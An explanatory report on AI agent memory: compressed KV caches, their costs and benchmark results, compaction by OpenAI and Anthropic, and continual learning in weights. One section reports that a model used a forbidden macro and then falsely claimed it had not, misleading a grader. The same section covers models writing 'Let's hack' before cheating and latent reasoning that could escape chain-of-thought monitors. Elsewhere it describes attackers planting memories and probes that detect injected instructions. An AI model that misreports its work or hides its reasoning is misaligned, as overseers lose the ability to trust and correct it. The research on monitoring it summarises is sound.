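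Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack*, had already done something similar by letting the Recurrent Memory Transformer search all its past memory vectors. In both designs, storage grows with the text, as in a KV cache. Shorter segments mean less compression and more copies to store. Behrouz and colleagues show that a simple version of their method becomes a form of attention when each segment is one token.

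## Whether the savings hold up in agent sessions

Most compression papers measure their savings on a document that never changes. An agent's history grows at every step, so the system has to keep compressing new material while the agent waits. The agent may also do extra work to make up for information lost in compression.

### Four costs behind "50 times smaller"

A system has to prepare a memory, store it between uses, load it onto the GPU, and attend to it for every new token. The table shows what each step requires for a 100,000-token history, assuming a model whose cache takes 147 kilobytes per token and a connection that moves 5 gigabytes per second.

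| Cost | Full KV cache | Cache 50 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Process 100,000 tokens | Process 100,000 tokens, then compress the result |
| Storing | 14.7 gigabytes | 0.29 gigabytes |
| Loading | 2.9 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Attending | 100,000 entries per new token | 2,000 entries per new token |

The "50 times smaller" figure applies to storing, loading and attending to the memory, but preparing it takes more compute. The savings also shrink in a live session, because agents usually keep recent text in full. If the 100,000 tokens in the table are compressed to 2,000 entries and the latest 20,000 tokens stay uncompressed, the model attends to 22,000 entries instead of 120,000, about 5.5 times fewer.

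Yang and colleagues count tool calls, memory access and retries as well as tokens in an agent's cost, and they compare costs only between agents that succeed about equally often. This matters for compression because an agent that has lost a search result can search again, which adds a tool call.

### Compressing a history while the agent works

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, tested cache compression on two search tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, an agent answers a hard question by searching a fixed collection of documents. In WideSearch, it collects many facts from the internet and puts them in a table. After each turn (some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response), the system shrinks that turn's cache to 20% of its entries and does not change it afterward. It leaves the instructions and the user's question uncompressed.

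The study compared Attention Matching with selection, which it calls token eviction. Both methods need sample queries that resemble those in later steps. Generating long conversations to get them would take too much time in a live session, so the researchers tried three faster sources: the queries at the token that ends the turn, the queries produced when the model repeats the turn, and the queries from the agent's next message, which meant waiting one turn.

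The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus and a score for correct table entries on WideSearch, both out of 100.

| Method and source of queries | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp-Plus, Gemma-4-E4B | WideSearch, Qwen3.5-4B | WideSearch, Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 46.0 | 33.0 | 44.6 | 31.9 |
| Eviction, repeated turn | 32.8 | 9.0 | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| Eviction, end of turn | 45.3 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 15.7 |
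| Eviction, next message | 44.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 | 25.9 |
| Attention Matching, repeated turn | 31.3 | 11.3 | 31.0 | 13.6 |
| Attention Matching, next message | 39.8 | 27.5 | 39.6 | 20.2 |

Waiting for the agent's next message before compressing usually worked better than the alternatives, and waiting three or five turns helped further but left more turns uncompressed. Keeping 10% of the entries instead of 20% lowered the score in every combination. Tenfold compression was therefore already too much for these fast methods, so the 50-fold figures from fixed documents are a poor guide to live sessions. Attention Matching also lost the clear lead over selection that it had on fixed documents, probably because its fitted values suit the sample queries better than the real queries.

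The scores don't show how the agent's behaviour changed. With eviction based on the next message, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 38 turns on BrowseComp-Plus instead of 20. In a separate comparison, end-of-turn eviction raised the share of searches that nearly duplicated an earlier one from 11.7% to 21.3%. The agent was apparently looking up facts again after compression had weakened its record of them. It could do this because the documents were still available, but an agent can't search for what a user said last week unless the system kept the text.

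Larger models lost less accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus. Both methods in this table used queries from the next message.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Average turns | Largest cache, in tokens | Questions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no compression | 52.5% | 18 | 612,900 | 217 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Attention Matching | 51.0% | 28 | 172,800 | 918 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, eviction | 52.0% | 31 | 175,200 | 717 |
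| Gemma-4-31B, no compression | 48.8% | 13 | 272,100 | 217 |
| Gemma-4-31B, Attention Matching | 50.0% | 17 | 99,600 | 364 |
| Gemma-4-31B, eviction | 50.8% | 18 | 121,300 | 324 |

Gemma's small gains are partly due to uncompressed runs running out of memory. The questions-per-hour figures come from a simulation that combined the lengths of the recorded sessions with measured token-generation speeds. The simulation leaves out the time spent searching and reading results, so agents that take more turns would lose some of this advantage in practice. It also reserves as much memory for every session as the longest one needs, which makes the uncompressed version look worse than it would on a server that shares memory flexibly between sessions.

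The gain comes from running more sessions at once. The Qwen simulation ran 8 sessions at a time without compression and 32 with it. Dividing those numbers by the hourly rates gives about 2.2 minutes of generation per question without compression, 2.1 with Attention Matching and 2.7 with eviction. For Gemma, the time rises from 2.2 minutes to 2.6 with Attention Matching and 3.0 with eviction. As with Still, the operator can serve more users, but each user waits about as long as before or longer.

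### Keeping cache entries after compaction

After ordinary compaction, the model has to recompute the keys and values of any text it kept. Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the extra tokens to process as

$$\Delta=\frac{N}{B-r}\,r$$

where $N$ is the length of the session, $B$ is the most the context may hold, and $r$ is how much each compaction keeps. For a session of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 8,000, keeping 4,000 tokens each time means reprocessing 32,000 in total. Keeping 7,000 leaves so little room that the agent compacts 32 times and reprocesses 224,000.

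KV-streams removes the unwanted entries inside the inference engine and leaves the others as they are, which avoids this extra processing. The researchers used it in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. In the training step, an attention mask hides the deleted text from later tokens, so the model can process the whole session in one pass.

With four ways of choosing what to keep, training took 3.7 to 11.3 times less computing time than with ordinary compaction on TextWorld games, and 1.2 to 3.1 times less on ALFWorld's household tasks, where sessions are shorter. Final success rates were similar or better.

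The method also worked on software engineering. Qwen3.5-4B learned to fix bugs while keeping the most recent half of its context at each compaction. It reached its best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs, after about 32 hours with KV-streams and 60 with ordinary compaction. A version that kept nearly the whole window took about 20 hours, while a model that never compacted took more than 65. Their final scores, 52.7% and 51.5%, were within the margin of error of each other. Each software result comes from a single training run.

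The kept entries can also carry information from deleted text. Penaloza and colleagues assigned a model a fruit, had it write out numbers, deleted the assignment, and asked it to pick the fruit from a list of five. After training, the model was always right if it had written enough numbers while the assignment was still visible. Ordinary compaction recomputes the entries, which would have erased this information.

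All these savings are in training time. A provider could use the same technique to make a trained agent cheaper to run, but its customers can't delete entries from the middle of a cache.

### When a compact cache pays for itself

Suppose an agent needs the same 100,000-token history in $n$ model calls, close enough together that the prompt cache doesn't expire. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of writing to a five-minute cache as $10 per million tokens.

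The summary in this example has 2,000 tokens. Reading the history costs 80 cents, writing the summary costs 8 cents, and putting it in the prompt cache costs 2 cents.

No provider publishes a price for making a compact cache, so the example assumes $2. That covers 80 cents to read the history and $1.20 for 24 minutes on a GPU rented at $3 an hour. Zweiger and colleagues' most accurate method took about 12 minutes for 60,000 tokens, but on a model that is probably much smaller than Fable, so $2 is probably too low. The example also assumes that the provider charges the same rate for the 2,000 compact entries as for cached tokens.

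| Method | Cost of $n$ uses, in dollars | 10 uses | 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rereading | $0.80n$ | $8.00 | $80.00 |
| Prompt caching | $1.00+0.02(n-1)$ | $1.18 | $2.98 |
| Summary, then caching | $0.90+0.0004(n-1)$ | $0.90 | $0.94 |
| Compact cache | $2.00+0.0004n$ | $2.00 | $2.04 |

The compact cache beats full rereading from the third use. To find when it beats prompt caching, set the two costs equal:

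$$2.00+0.0004n=0.98+0.02n\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{1.02}{0.0196}\approx 52$$

So the compressed cache becomes cheaper at the 53rd use. By then, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step has produced more than 100,000 new tokens, which also need compressing. Zweiger and colleagues needed 15 GPU-hours to train a cache by gradient descent on 60,000 tokens. At that rate, training would cost at least $45, and the cache would become cheaper only after more than 2,200 uses.

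A compact cache always takes more total compute than a summary, because it takes more to make and the same amount to reread. The extra compute is worthwhile only if the cache gives better answers, as it might on patient records, where summaries failed badly.

The break-even point varies with each model's prices. The table uses prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* guide for Opus 5.5, OpenAI's *Flagship models* list and Google Cloud. It assumes a compact cache costs $2 for every model.

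| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | First use at which the compact cache is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | 53rd |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | 78th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | 27th |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $3.75 from January 12, 2027 | $0.15 | 112th |

Falling prices have weakened the case for compact caches. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the price of rereading processed text fell by 75% with Fable 5.1. On the same assumptions, the compact cache would have been cheaper from the 9th use with the June version of Fable, but only from the 32nd with Fable 5.1.

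Extra turns can also cancel a saving. Qwen3.5-27B took 13 more turns with eviction. If an agent made one web search in each extra turn, at Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, that would add 13 cents, as much as reading the cached history six and a half times.

### The right baseline depends on the gaps

Within a session, prompt caching is the fair baseline because it is already standard. Comparing a new method with full rereading, as Memorilla's speed test does, makes the method look much better than it is. TTT-E2E processes a long prompt faster, which is a fair advantage on the first reading, but a cached transformer doesn't need to process that prompt again.

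Compact caches are more likely to save money when an agent returns after a long gap. If it returns once a day, its prompt cache has expired, and processing the history again costs 80 cents or more. A $2 compact cache would pay for itself within three days if storing it cost little.

Google charges 5 cents an hour to store a 100,000-token cache for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 7.5 cents to process those tokens again. After about 80 minutes without use, it's cheaper to delete the cache and reprocess the text later. At the same storage price per token, a cache 50 times smaller could be kept unused for about three days before deleting it became cheaper.

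But an agent that returns after a gap can also search its text. A search that adds 6,000 tokens to the prompt, about as many as BRIDGE does, costs 4.8 cents with Fable 5.2, so the compact cache would become cheaper only at the 43rd query. OpenAI's hosted file search adds a quarter of a cent per call. Across sessions, a compact cache should therefore be compared with text search, provided the search finds the right passages. The cache may be worth the extra money if the answer depends on evidence scattered through the whole history.

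### A separate memory for every user and every model

A service has to store a separate cache for each user. At 0.29 gigabytes each, compact caches for a million users would take about 295 terabytes, compared with 0.4 terabytes for their histories as text. At OpenAI's file storage price of 10 cents per gigabyte per day, each cache would cost about $10 a year and each text history less than 2 cents. The service also has to load the right cache before each session and delete every copy when a user leaves.

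Each new model requires new caches, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. At $2 each, rebuilding caches for a million users would cost $2 million every time the service switched models. The service could instead rebuild each cache when its user returned, but that user would have to wait for the new cache or start from text. If a user made fewer than 53 calls before the next release, the savings would not cover the cost of the cache.

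Reusing old caches could avoid some of this work. Penaloza and colleagues kept their old caches while training made small updates to the model's weights, because recomputing them after each update would have lost much of the saving. A new release can change a model far more, and Tao and colleagues found that old caches remain usable after some updates but not others.

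## What is lost when people cannot read or edit the memory

Suppose a coding agent sends customer data to the wrong server because its notes contain an old address. If the notes are text, a developer can search for the address, see when the agent wrote it down, and correct it. She can also check whether the address came from a web page that an attacker planted. She can delete a former colleague's phone number from the same file and hand the file to whoever takes over the project.

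The table shows what these jobs involve with other kinds of memory.

| Job | Saved cache | Compressed tokens | Memory pool | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why the agent acted | Attention points to places in the text, though each entry also reflects earlier text | Attention points to a passage at best | Possible if each vector comes from one document, as in Memorilla | No separate entry to trace |
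| Correct a false belief | Recompute everything after the changed token | Compress the corrected text again | Replace the document's vector, if it has its own | Train again, which may change other answers |
| Delete a person's data | Rebuild without her text | Rebuild without her text | Delete the vectors of her documents, if they are separate | Discard a separate adapter, or retrain |
| Spot planted instructions | Search the source text, or run a classifier on the vectors | Same as for a cache | Same as for a cache | Search the training text, or test the model's behaviour |
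| Hand the work to a colleague | Only with the same model | Only with the same model | Only with the same models | Only with the same model |

Most of the workable options need the original text or a record of where each vector came from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes such a record, which could include each stored item's source and date, who authorised it, whom it applies to, and which actions it influenced. A system could attach these labels to a vector as easily as to a sentence. The labels would help a developer find and delete the right vector, but not see what it contains.

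This matters most for planted content, which a developer could read directly if the memory were text. Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a false memory in an ordinary session and have it take effect long after that session ends. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to detect that an agent has encountered planted instructions. A successful probe doesn't reveal what it has picked up on, so the paper tries to match its output to a list of possible explanations.

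### OpenAI's encrypted compaction

OpenAI already offers a form of memory that developers can't read. When a conversation passes a set length, OpenAI's server replaces earlier history with an encrypted item, which the developer's program sends back with the next request. In its documentation, OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

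Anyone with the key can read encrypted text, so OpenAI could show the text to a customer or an auditor. Latent memory, such as a KV cache or a set of compressed tokens, would still be only numbers after decryption.

Public evidence suggests that OpenAI's item contains text. The same documentation repeatedly calls it a "summary", a word that an earlier version, OpenAI's *Compaction*, did not use. When compaction runs automatically, the item also stores the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation. *Reverse-Engineering Codex* (2026) describes an outside experiment that starts from the premise that the item holds a model-written summary. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a text summary when it runs another company's model.

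In the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, however, a developer quotes older documentation saying that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding". This could refer to stored vectors, but it could also loosely describe a summary that includes hidden reasoning. A text summary is likely but unconfirmed, because the documentation doesn't specify the format.

If OpenAI's compaction item contains hidden reasoning, that would explain why it is encrypted. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a blog post by a cryptographer, explains that both OpenAI and Anthropic send developers encrypted copies of a model's private reasoning, which the developers send back with later requests. This lets the model continue its reasoning even if the provider stores nothing between requests. OpenAI's compaction also works for customers who don't want OpenAI to keep their data.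 These customers can erase the memory by deleting the item, but they have no direct way to check whether it mentions a particular person.

Developers can still test the item by asking the model questions. One developer in the forum thread did this and reported that the answer was completely accurate. Another complained that users can't see how good the compaction is. That developer advised applying it only to the oldest parts of a conversation, and warned that anyone who uses the item and discards the original conversation is tied to OpenAI.

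Encryption has also hidden some of the instructions that agents pass to each other. The Decoder reported that Codex's session history showed an unreadable string in place of the task an agent had given to a subagent. This happened with the two larger versions of GPT-5.6, while the smallest still used readable instructions. Developers asked OpenAI to save a readable copy on their own machines.

Anthropic's compaction is much easier to inspect. *Compaction overview* explains that Claude writes a summary to replace the older turns, and the developer can keep recent turns word for word. *Compaction* includes the default summary prompt, which developers can replace with their own. A developer who finds the wrong port number can also write her own summary and send that instead. If she does, any recent turns she keeps lose their private reasoning on models that would otherwise preserve it between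 turns.

If OpenAI's item is text, the two companies may be storing much the same thing, and the difference between them is a policy that OpenAI could change. A company that stored vectors would need a reliable way to translate them into text before it could make the same change.

### Hidden beliefs and intentions

The most serious objection to latent memory is that it could remove a way of noticing what an agent believes or plans to do. The argument builds on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and safety organisations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is about the reasoning a model writes before it answers, called its chain of thought.

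In a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones. It can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Current models mostly write this text in ordinary language, so people can check it. For example, models that were about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues warn that models that reason in vectors might not need to write down any of their thoughts.

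The paper is about reasoning during a task, but its argument also applies to some kinds of stored memory. Saving an ordinary KV cache creates no new path for information, because each layer's entries still come from the layer below, as they did when the model first read the text. Compressed tokens create a new path because the encoder's final outputs go back into the first layer of the model that reads them. Test-time training creates another, because errors at the top of the model change weights further down. A long series of these weight updates could, in principle, carry reasoning that the agent never wrote out. Memory also lasts longer than a chain of thought, so a mistaken belief stored in it could affect an agent's decisions for months.

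Even a cache can hold information that is missing from the visible text. In the fruit experiment by Penaloza and colleagues, the model still used an assignment that the system had deleted from the text. This shows that deleting an instruction from the text may not delete it from the memory, though it doesn't show that agents form secret plans.

One response is to require a translation into text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses how a developer could argue that a powerful model is safe to use. It concludes that such a model's reasoning must stay in a form people can monitor, which might mean training a second model to translate it.

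Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much monitoring suffers when reasoning is latent. They gave small models maths problems and commonsense questions, sometimes with a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is 1020". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. After being trained to use hints, two latent-reasoning models solved about 54% of the maths problems without a hint and more than 93% with one. A monitor had to tell from a single run with the hint whether the hint had changed the answer.

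The most consistent monitor was a probe on the model's internal states as it wrote the answer, and it worked for both written and latent reasoning. Written reasoning helped in maths, where a hinted answer often didn't match the working. A monitor trained on latent steps turned into words did about as well in maths but not on the commonsense questions.

This is good evidence that latent reasoning can be monitored at least partly. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and each probe learned to detect one known behaviour from labelled examples. Someone checking a year-old memory may not know which false belief to look for.

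### Turning vectors back into words

A general translator would solve that problem, and Anthropic has built one for a model's activations, the vectors it computes while it processes text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy, $V$, describes an activation $h$ in words. The other, $R$, has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training minimises the average error

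$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$:

$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Theirs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation did not survive the trip through words.

Descriptions of the model's activations sometimes revealed things that it had not written. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script despite instructions not to, then added a line saying it had used none. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers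 to faulty training data.

However, the descriptions contained false statements about the text at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "a substantial rate", and further training did not reduce this rate. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that was not in the text. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A translator with these faults might correctly report that a memory concerns the port of a staging server, but get the port number wrong.

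The method can also edit an activation. When the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the original activation. This worked only about half the time, so it is far too unreliable for correcting a stored detail such as a port number.

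In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce false descriptions by first rebuilding the source text from the activation. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text, which people can inspect. Their method improved on the best earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points in recovering the gist and up to 9.3 in recovering details. Rebuilt text can still mislead, as NextMem's altered biography shows.

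Both methods read ordinary activations. Compressed tokens and trained caches come from a different process, so they would probably need translators of their own.

### Misleading notes and readable copies

Supporters of latent memory can reply that text doesn't reliably reveal what a model believes either. Korbak and colleagues accept that written reasoning is incomplete and that a model may learn to hide its intentions. The false statement about macros was readable. In another of Anthropic's tests, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An agent that wrote notes this way would leave a misleading record.

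Notes can also do harm without being deceptive. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which a memory kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source. The agent became confidently wrong and did worse than with an empty memory. People also can't correct notes they don't know about. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's explicit authorisation.

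Despite these good reasons to distrust notes, they are still easier to check than vectors. A developer can compare a suspicious note with the session log, as Claude did when it corrected its error about the mountain in Pokémon. To check a vector, she needs access to the model and a tool to translate the vector into text, and that tool makes mistakes too.

One compromise is to keep a readable copy beside the latent memory. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, would let an agent show users an unencrypted summary after compaction. The displayed summary "should faithfully represent the retained summary", but this wording alone gives users no way to check that it does.

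How closely a plain-text copy must match the latent memory depends on what the copy is for. A colleague taking over a project needs accurate notes, even if they differ from what the old agent remembered. A developer monitoring the agent needs a copy that matches what the model uses. If the copy lists the correct port, 9443, but the latent memory contains 8443, the developer will approve the copy and the agent will connect to the wrong port.

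The safest design is to build the vectors only from the readable copy. The compressor could still distort the text, but every correction to the text would reach the model once the system rebuilt the vectors. If the agent writes its latent memory and a description of it separately, nothing ensures that they agree. A tester could ask the model the same questions once with the latent memory and once with the description, then compare the probabilities of its answers. This test would catch a wrong port number, but could easily miss an instruction that takes effect only in a rare situation.

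Building everything from text also gives up one attraction of latent memory, its ability to store patterns nobody has put into words. A user vector learned from thousands of clicks has no useful readable original, since a list of the clicks doesn't show what the model inferred from them.

### Correcting and erasing what an agent has learned

The most dependable way to correct or erase latent memory is to change the source text and rebuild. This is fairly easy for a compact cache that covers one document, but takes much more work for a model that trains while it reads, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. To remove Tuesday's session completely, the system has to return to Monday's weights and reprocess everything after Tuesday, which it can do only if it has kept that text.

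Model editing is quicker. It changes the weights just enough to alter a particular answer, but other answers can change too. In a matrix $W$ like the simplest neural memory, the smallest change that makes the key $k$ return a new value $v$ also moves the output for any other key $k'$ by

$$\frac{k\cdot k'}{k\cdot k}\,(v-Wk)$$

Correcting the staging server's port also moves the output for the database's port by 60% of the correction if their keys have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Real models are more complicated, but the same sort of damage occurs in them, as it did to MemoryLLM's knowledge of unrelated facts.

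Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Ding and colleagues review several difficulties. A rephrased question can recover a concept that the model appeared to have lost. When training has several stages, matching a model that never saw the data requires a record of every stage and its order, which most agent memories don't keep. A dishonest company can keep the data and still pass a test meant to confirm its removal. If a LoRA adapter was trained on one user's data, a company can delete the whole adapter, so the survey's description of weights as opaque to deletion is too strong for that case.

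Text systems are better at deletion in principle, but they often do it badly. If an agent has used a message to write a summary, deleting the message leaves the summary in place. In a benchmark that Ding and colleagues describe, memory systems scored 3% and 1% on two tests of whether a change reached the entries that depended on it. An append-only log makes an agent's actions easier to trace, but it conflicts with any duty to delete. Still, a company can search all the copies of a text memory for a person's name.

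That duty can be legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. The right has exceptions, including for legal obligations and legal claims. It covers information relating to an identifiable person, with no exception for formats that people can't read. A vector stored under a customer's name would therefore probably count as personal data, especially since user vectors can reveal personality traits.

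A company can most easily meet such a request by keeping each user's vectors, cache or adapter separate. Removing one user's data from a shared pool or shared weights is much harder. Even with separate memories, if Maria asks a company to erase her data, her details may also be in the memory of a colleague's agent. A text search could find her name in a plain-text memory, but with vectors the company would have to rely on labels or rebuild every memory whose source text mentions her.

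Researchers have paid little attention to these problems. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting state, and a single work could fall into several categories.

| What the work deals with | Number of works | Share of the 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
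| Rolling back decisions based on it | 27 | 6% |

The collection is incomplete, and most of the searches targeted work on control and deletion, so the imbalance may be larger in the field than in the collection. None of the 435 works reported how often an agent recovered after its memory was corrupted, or what recovery required.

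## Whether learning in the weights will make memory files obsolete

A developer can correct an agent's notes in seconds, but accurate notes may not make the agent better at its job. Critics of memory files argue that reading about a job is different from having learned it. People become skilled because experience changes their brains, and these critics expect agents to improve the same way, by changing their weights as they work. Researchers call this continual learning when the model keeps its earlier abilities as it gains new ones.

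### Skills that are hard to write down

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his show. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he gives the models five out of ten for simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. His main complaint is that they never improve. His human editors got steadily better by noticing many small things about what the audience liked, but he could only rewrite a model's prompt.

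He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No beginner could play Charlie Parker from those instructions, however good they became.

Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he rewrites a model's bad paragraphs, its later suggestions improve, but the improvement disappears when the session ends. He expects session summaries to be too "brittle" to preserve such improvements outside software engineering, and they sometimes fail there too. Claude Code often undid an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the optimisation. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

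The saxophone comparison is convincing for physical skills and taste, but less so for much office work. A current model is more like an experienced musician joining a new band, who may need only a page of notes on how the band plays each song. Anthropic's tests showed that models have become much better at writing such notes since 2025. The lost optimisation supports keeping the full log as much as it supports changing the weights.

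In a later essay, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that AI companies pay for training environments to teach models skills such as using Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they believe the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent will have to keep revising what it has learned. That is a good reason to keep learning, but it doesn't determine where the results should be stored. A changing world is also a reason to use a memory that people can update quickly.

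### Training on experience

The simplest way to put experience into the weights is to fine-tune the model on what it has read, but this works surprisingly badly. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) had models study SQuAD passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages again. The table gives the share of questions the models answered correctly after studying one passage or 200.

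| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Google's sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Google's sleep method without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

SEAL, a 2025 method, trains a model to write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of study material about it. The system then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set and tests the copies. A set gets a reward of 1 if it improved its copy and 0 if it didn't, and the model learns to write more material like the sets that worked.

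SEAL needs a separate fine-tuning run for each reward, which limits how much material it can try. Behrouz and colleagues add that repeating the process can lead to catastrophic forgetting, where new training destroys earlier abilities. Sutton and Javed object to all synthetic data, calling it "a big mistake". SEAL's scores suggest that synthetic data can work for learning facts, but they provide little evidence about learning a job. SEAL also writes its lessons as text before training on them, so a company could keep that text as a memory file.

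Another approach limits forgetting by changing fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), researchers at Meta gave a model a large table of memory vectors, of which each token uses only a few. Training on new facts changes only the vectors that those facts use much more than ordinary text does. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on Natural Questions, which tested older knowledge, by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning.

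This is a large improvement, but an agent would have to learn new facts repeatedly. If each batch lowered the score by another 11%, only 31% of the original score would remain after ten batches.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from Sakana AI, trains one network to read a document and produce a LoRA adapter in a single pass, much as Profile-to-PEFT does for a user's profile. This avoids a separate training run for each document. With the adapter loaded, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in context. Using this method, the model found nearly all the facts planted in texts more than four times longer than its context window.

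### Google's sleep phase

Google researchers have proposed a more ambitious system, in which a model alternates between working and sleeping. Behrouz and colleagues made a version of the paper public in September 2025, and Google Research announced the system in *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026. The system builds on Hope, the model whose networks update at different rates.

While awake, the model takes in new text, and its fast networks change often. During sleep it receives little or no new input and goes through two stages.

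The first stage, consolidation, moves what the fast networks have learned into slower ones. The system switches on spare parameters in a slower network, then trains the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller version would write. This reverses the usual direction of distillation, from a large model to a small one, so that the new knowledge has its own parameters and overwrites less. The system then clears the parameters that earlier sleeps had added to the fast network so that it can learn more.

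The second stage, which Google calls dreaming, changes the model's weights, unlike the process of the same name in Anthropic's products, which rewrites notes. Google's version extends SEAL. As the model writes training material, the system brings in randomly chosen parts of the network to encourage connections between unrelated subjects. It keeps the material that seems likely to change the model most, plus some random samples, and rewards the material that improves a fine-tuned copy of the model.

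In the SQuAD test, dreaming produced most of the benefit. With one passage, the full method scored 17.0 points higher than no training, and removing dreaming cut that gain by 13.2 points. Consolidation mattered more in a test where models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other. An ordinary model lost most of its gains, while a model with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. With either fine-tuning or Cartridges, the model badly forgot at least one of the languages.

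Consolidation also improved mathematical reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for the best alternative. On few-shot ARC puzzles, the full method solved 80% and SEAL 72.5%, but the test used only eight held-out puzzles.

These results are far from showing that an agent could do without files. After studying a passage, the model still got more than half the questions about it wrong, while an agent with a file could have looked up the passage. Two languages and 200 passages are also very little material compared with a year of work. The spare parameters will eventually run out unless the company keeps adding more.

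Another paper with a similar title, *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), uses sleep for a narrower purpose. Its model converts recent context into fast-changing weights before clearing the KV cache, mainly to handle long tasks.

### Why companies may keep the files

Many of the facts an agent needs change faster than a model could sensibly retrain. If an agent's model retrained every night and the staging server moved to port 9443 at ten in the morning, the agent would need the new port number in text at least until that night's retraining, because its weights would still encode the old one.

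It is also hard to know what a continually trained model has learned, and when. An ordinary model has one fixed knowledge cutoff, but Forrester (2026), in *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, worries that with a sleeping model the cutoff becomes "a schedule you cannot see". A log of training data would help, but someone would have to keep it, and it might not show where a belief came from, since a model can combine many sources into one belief.

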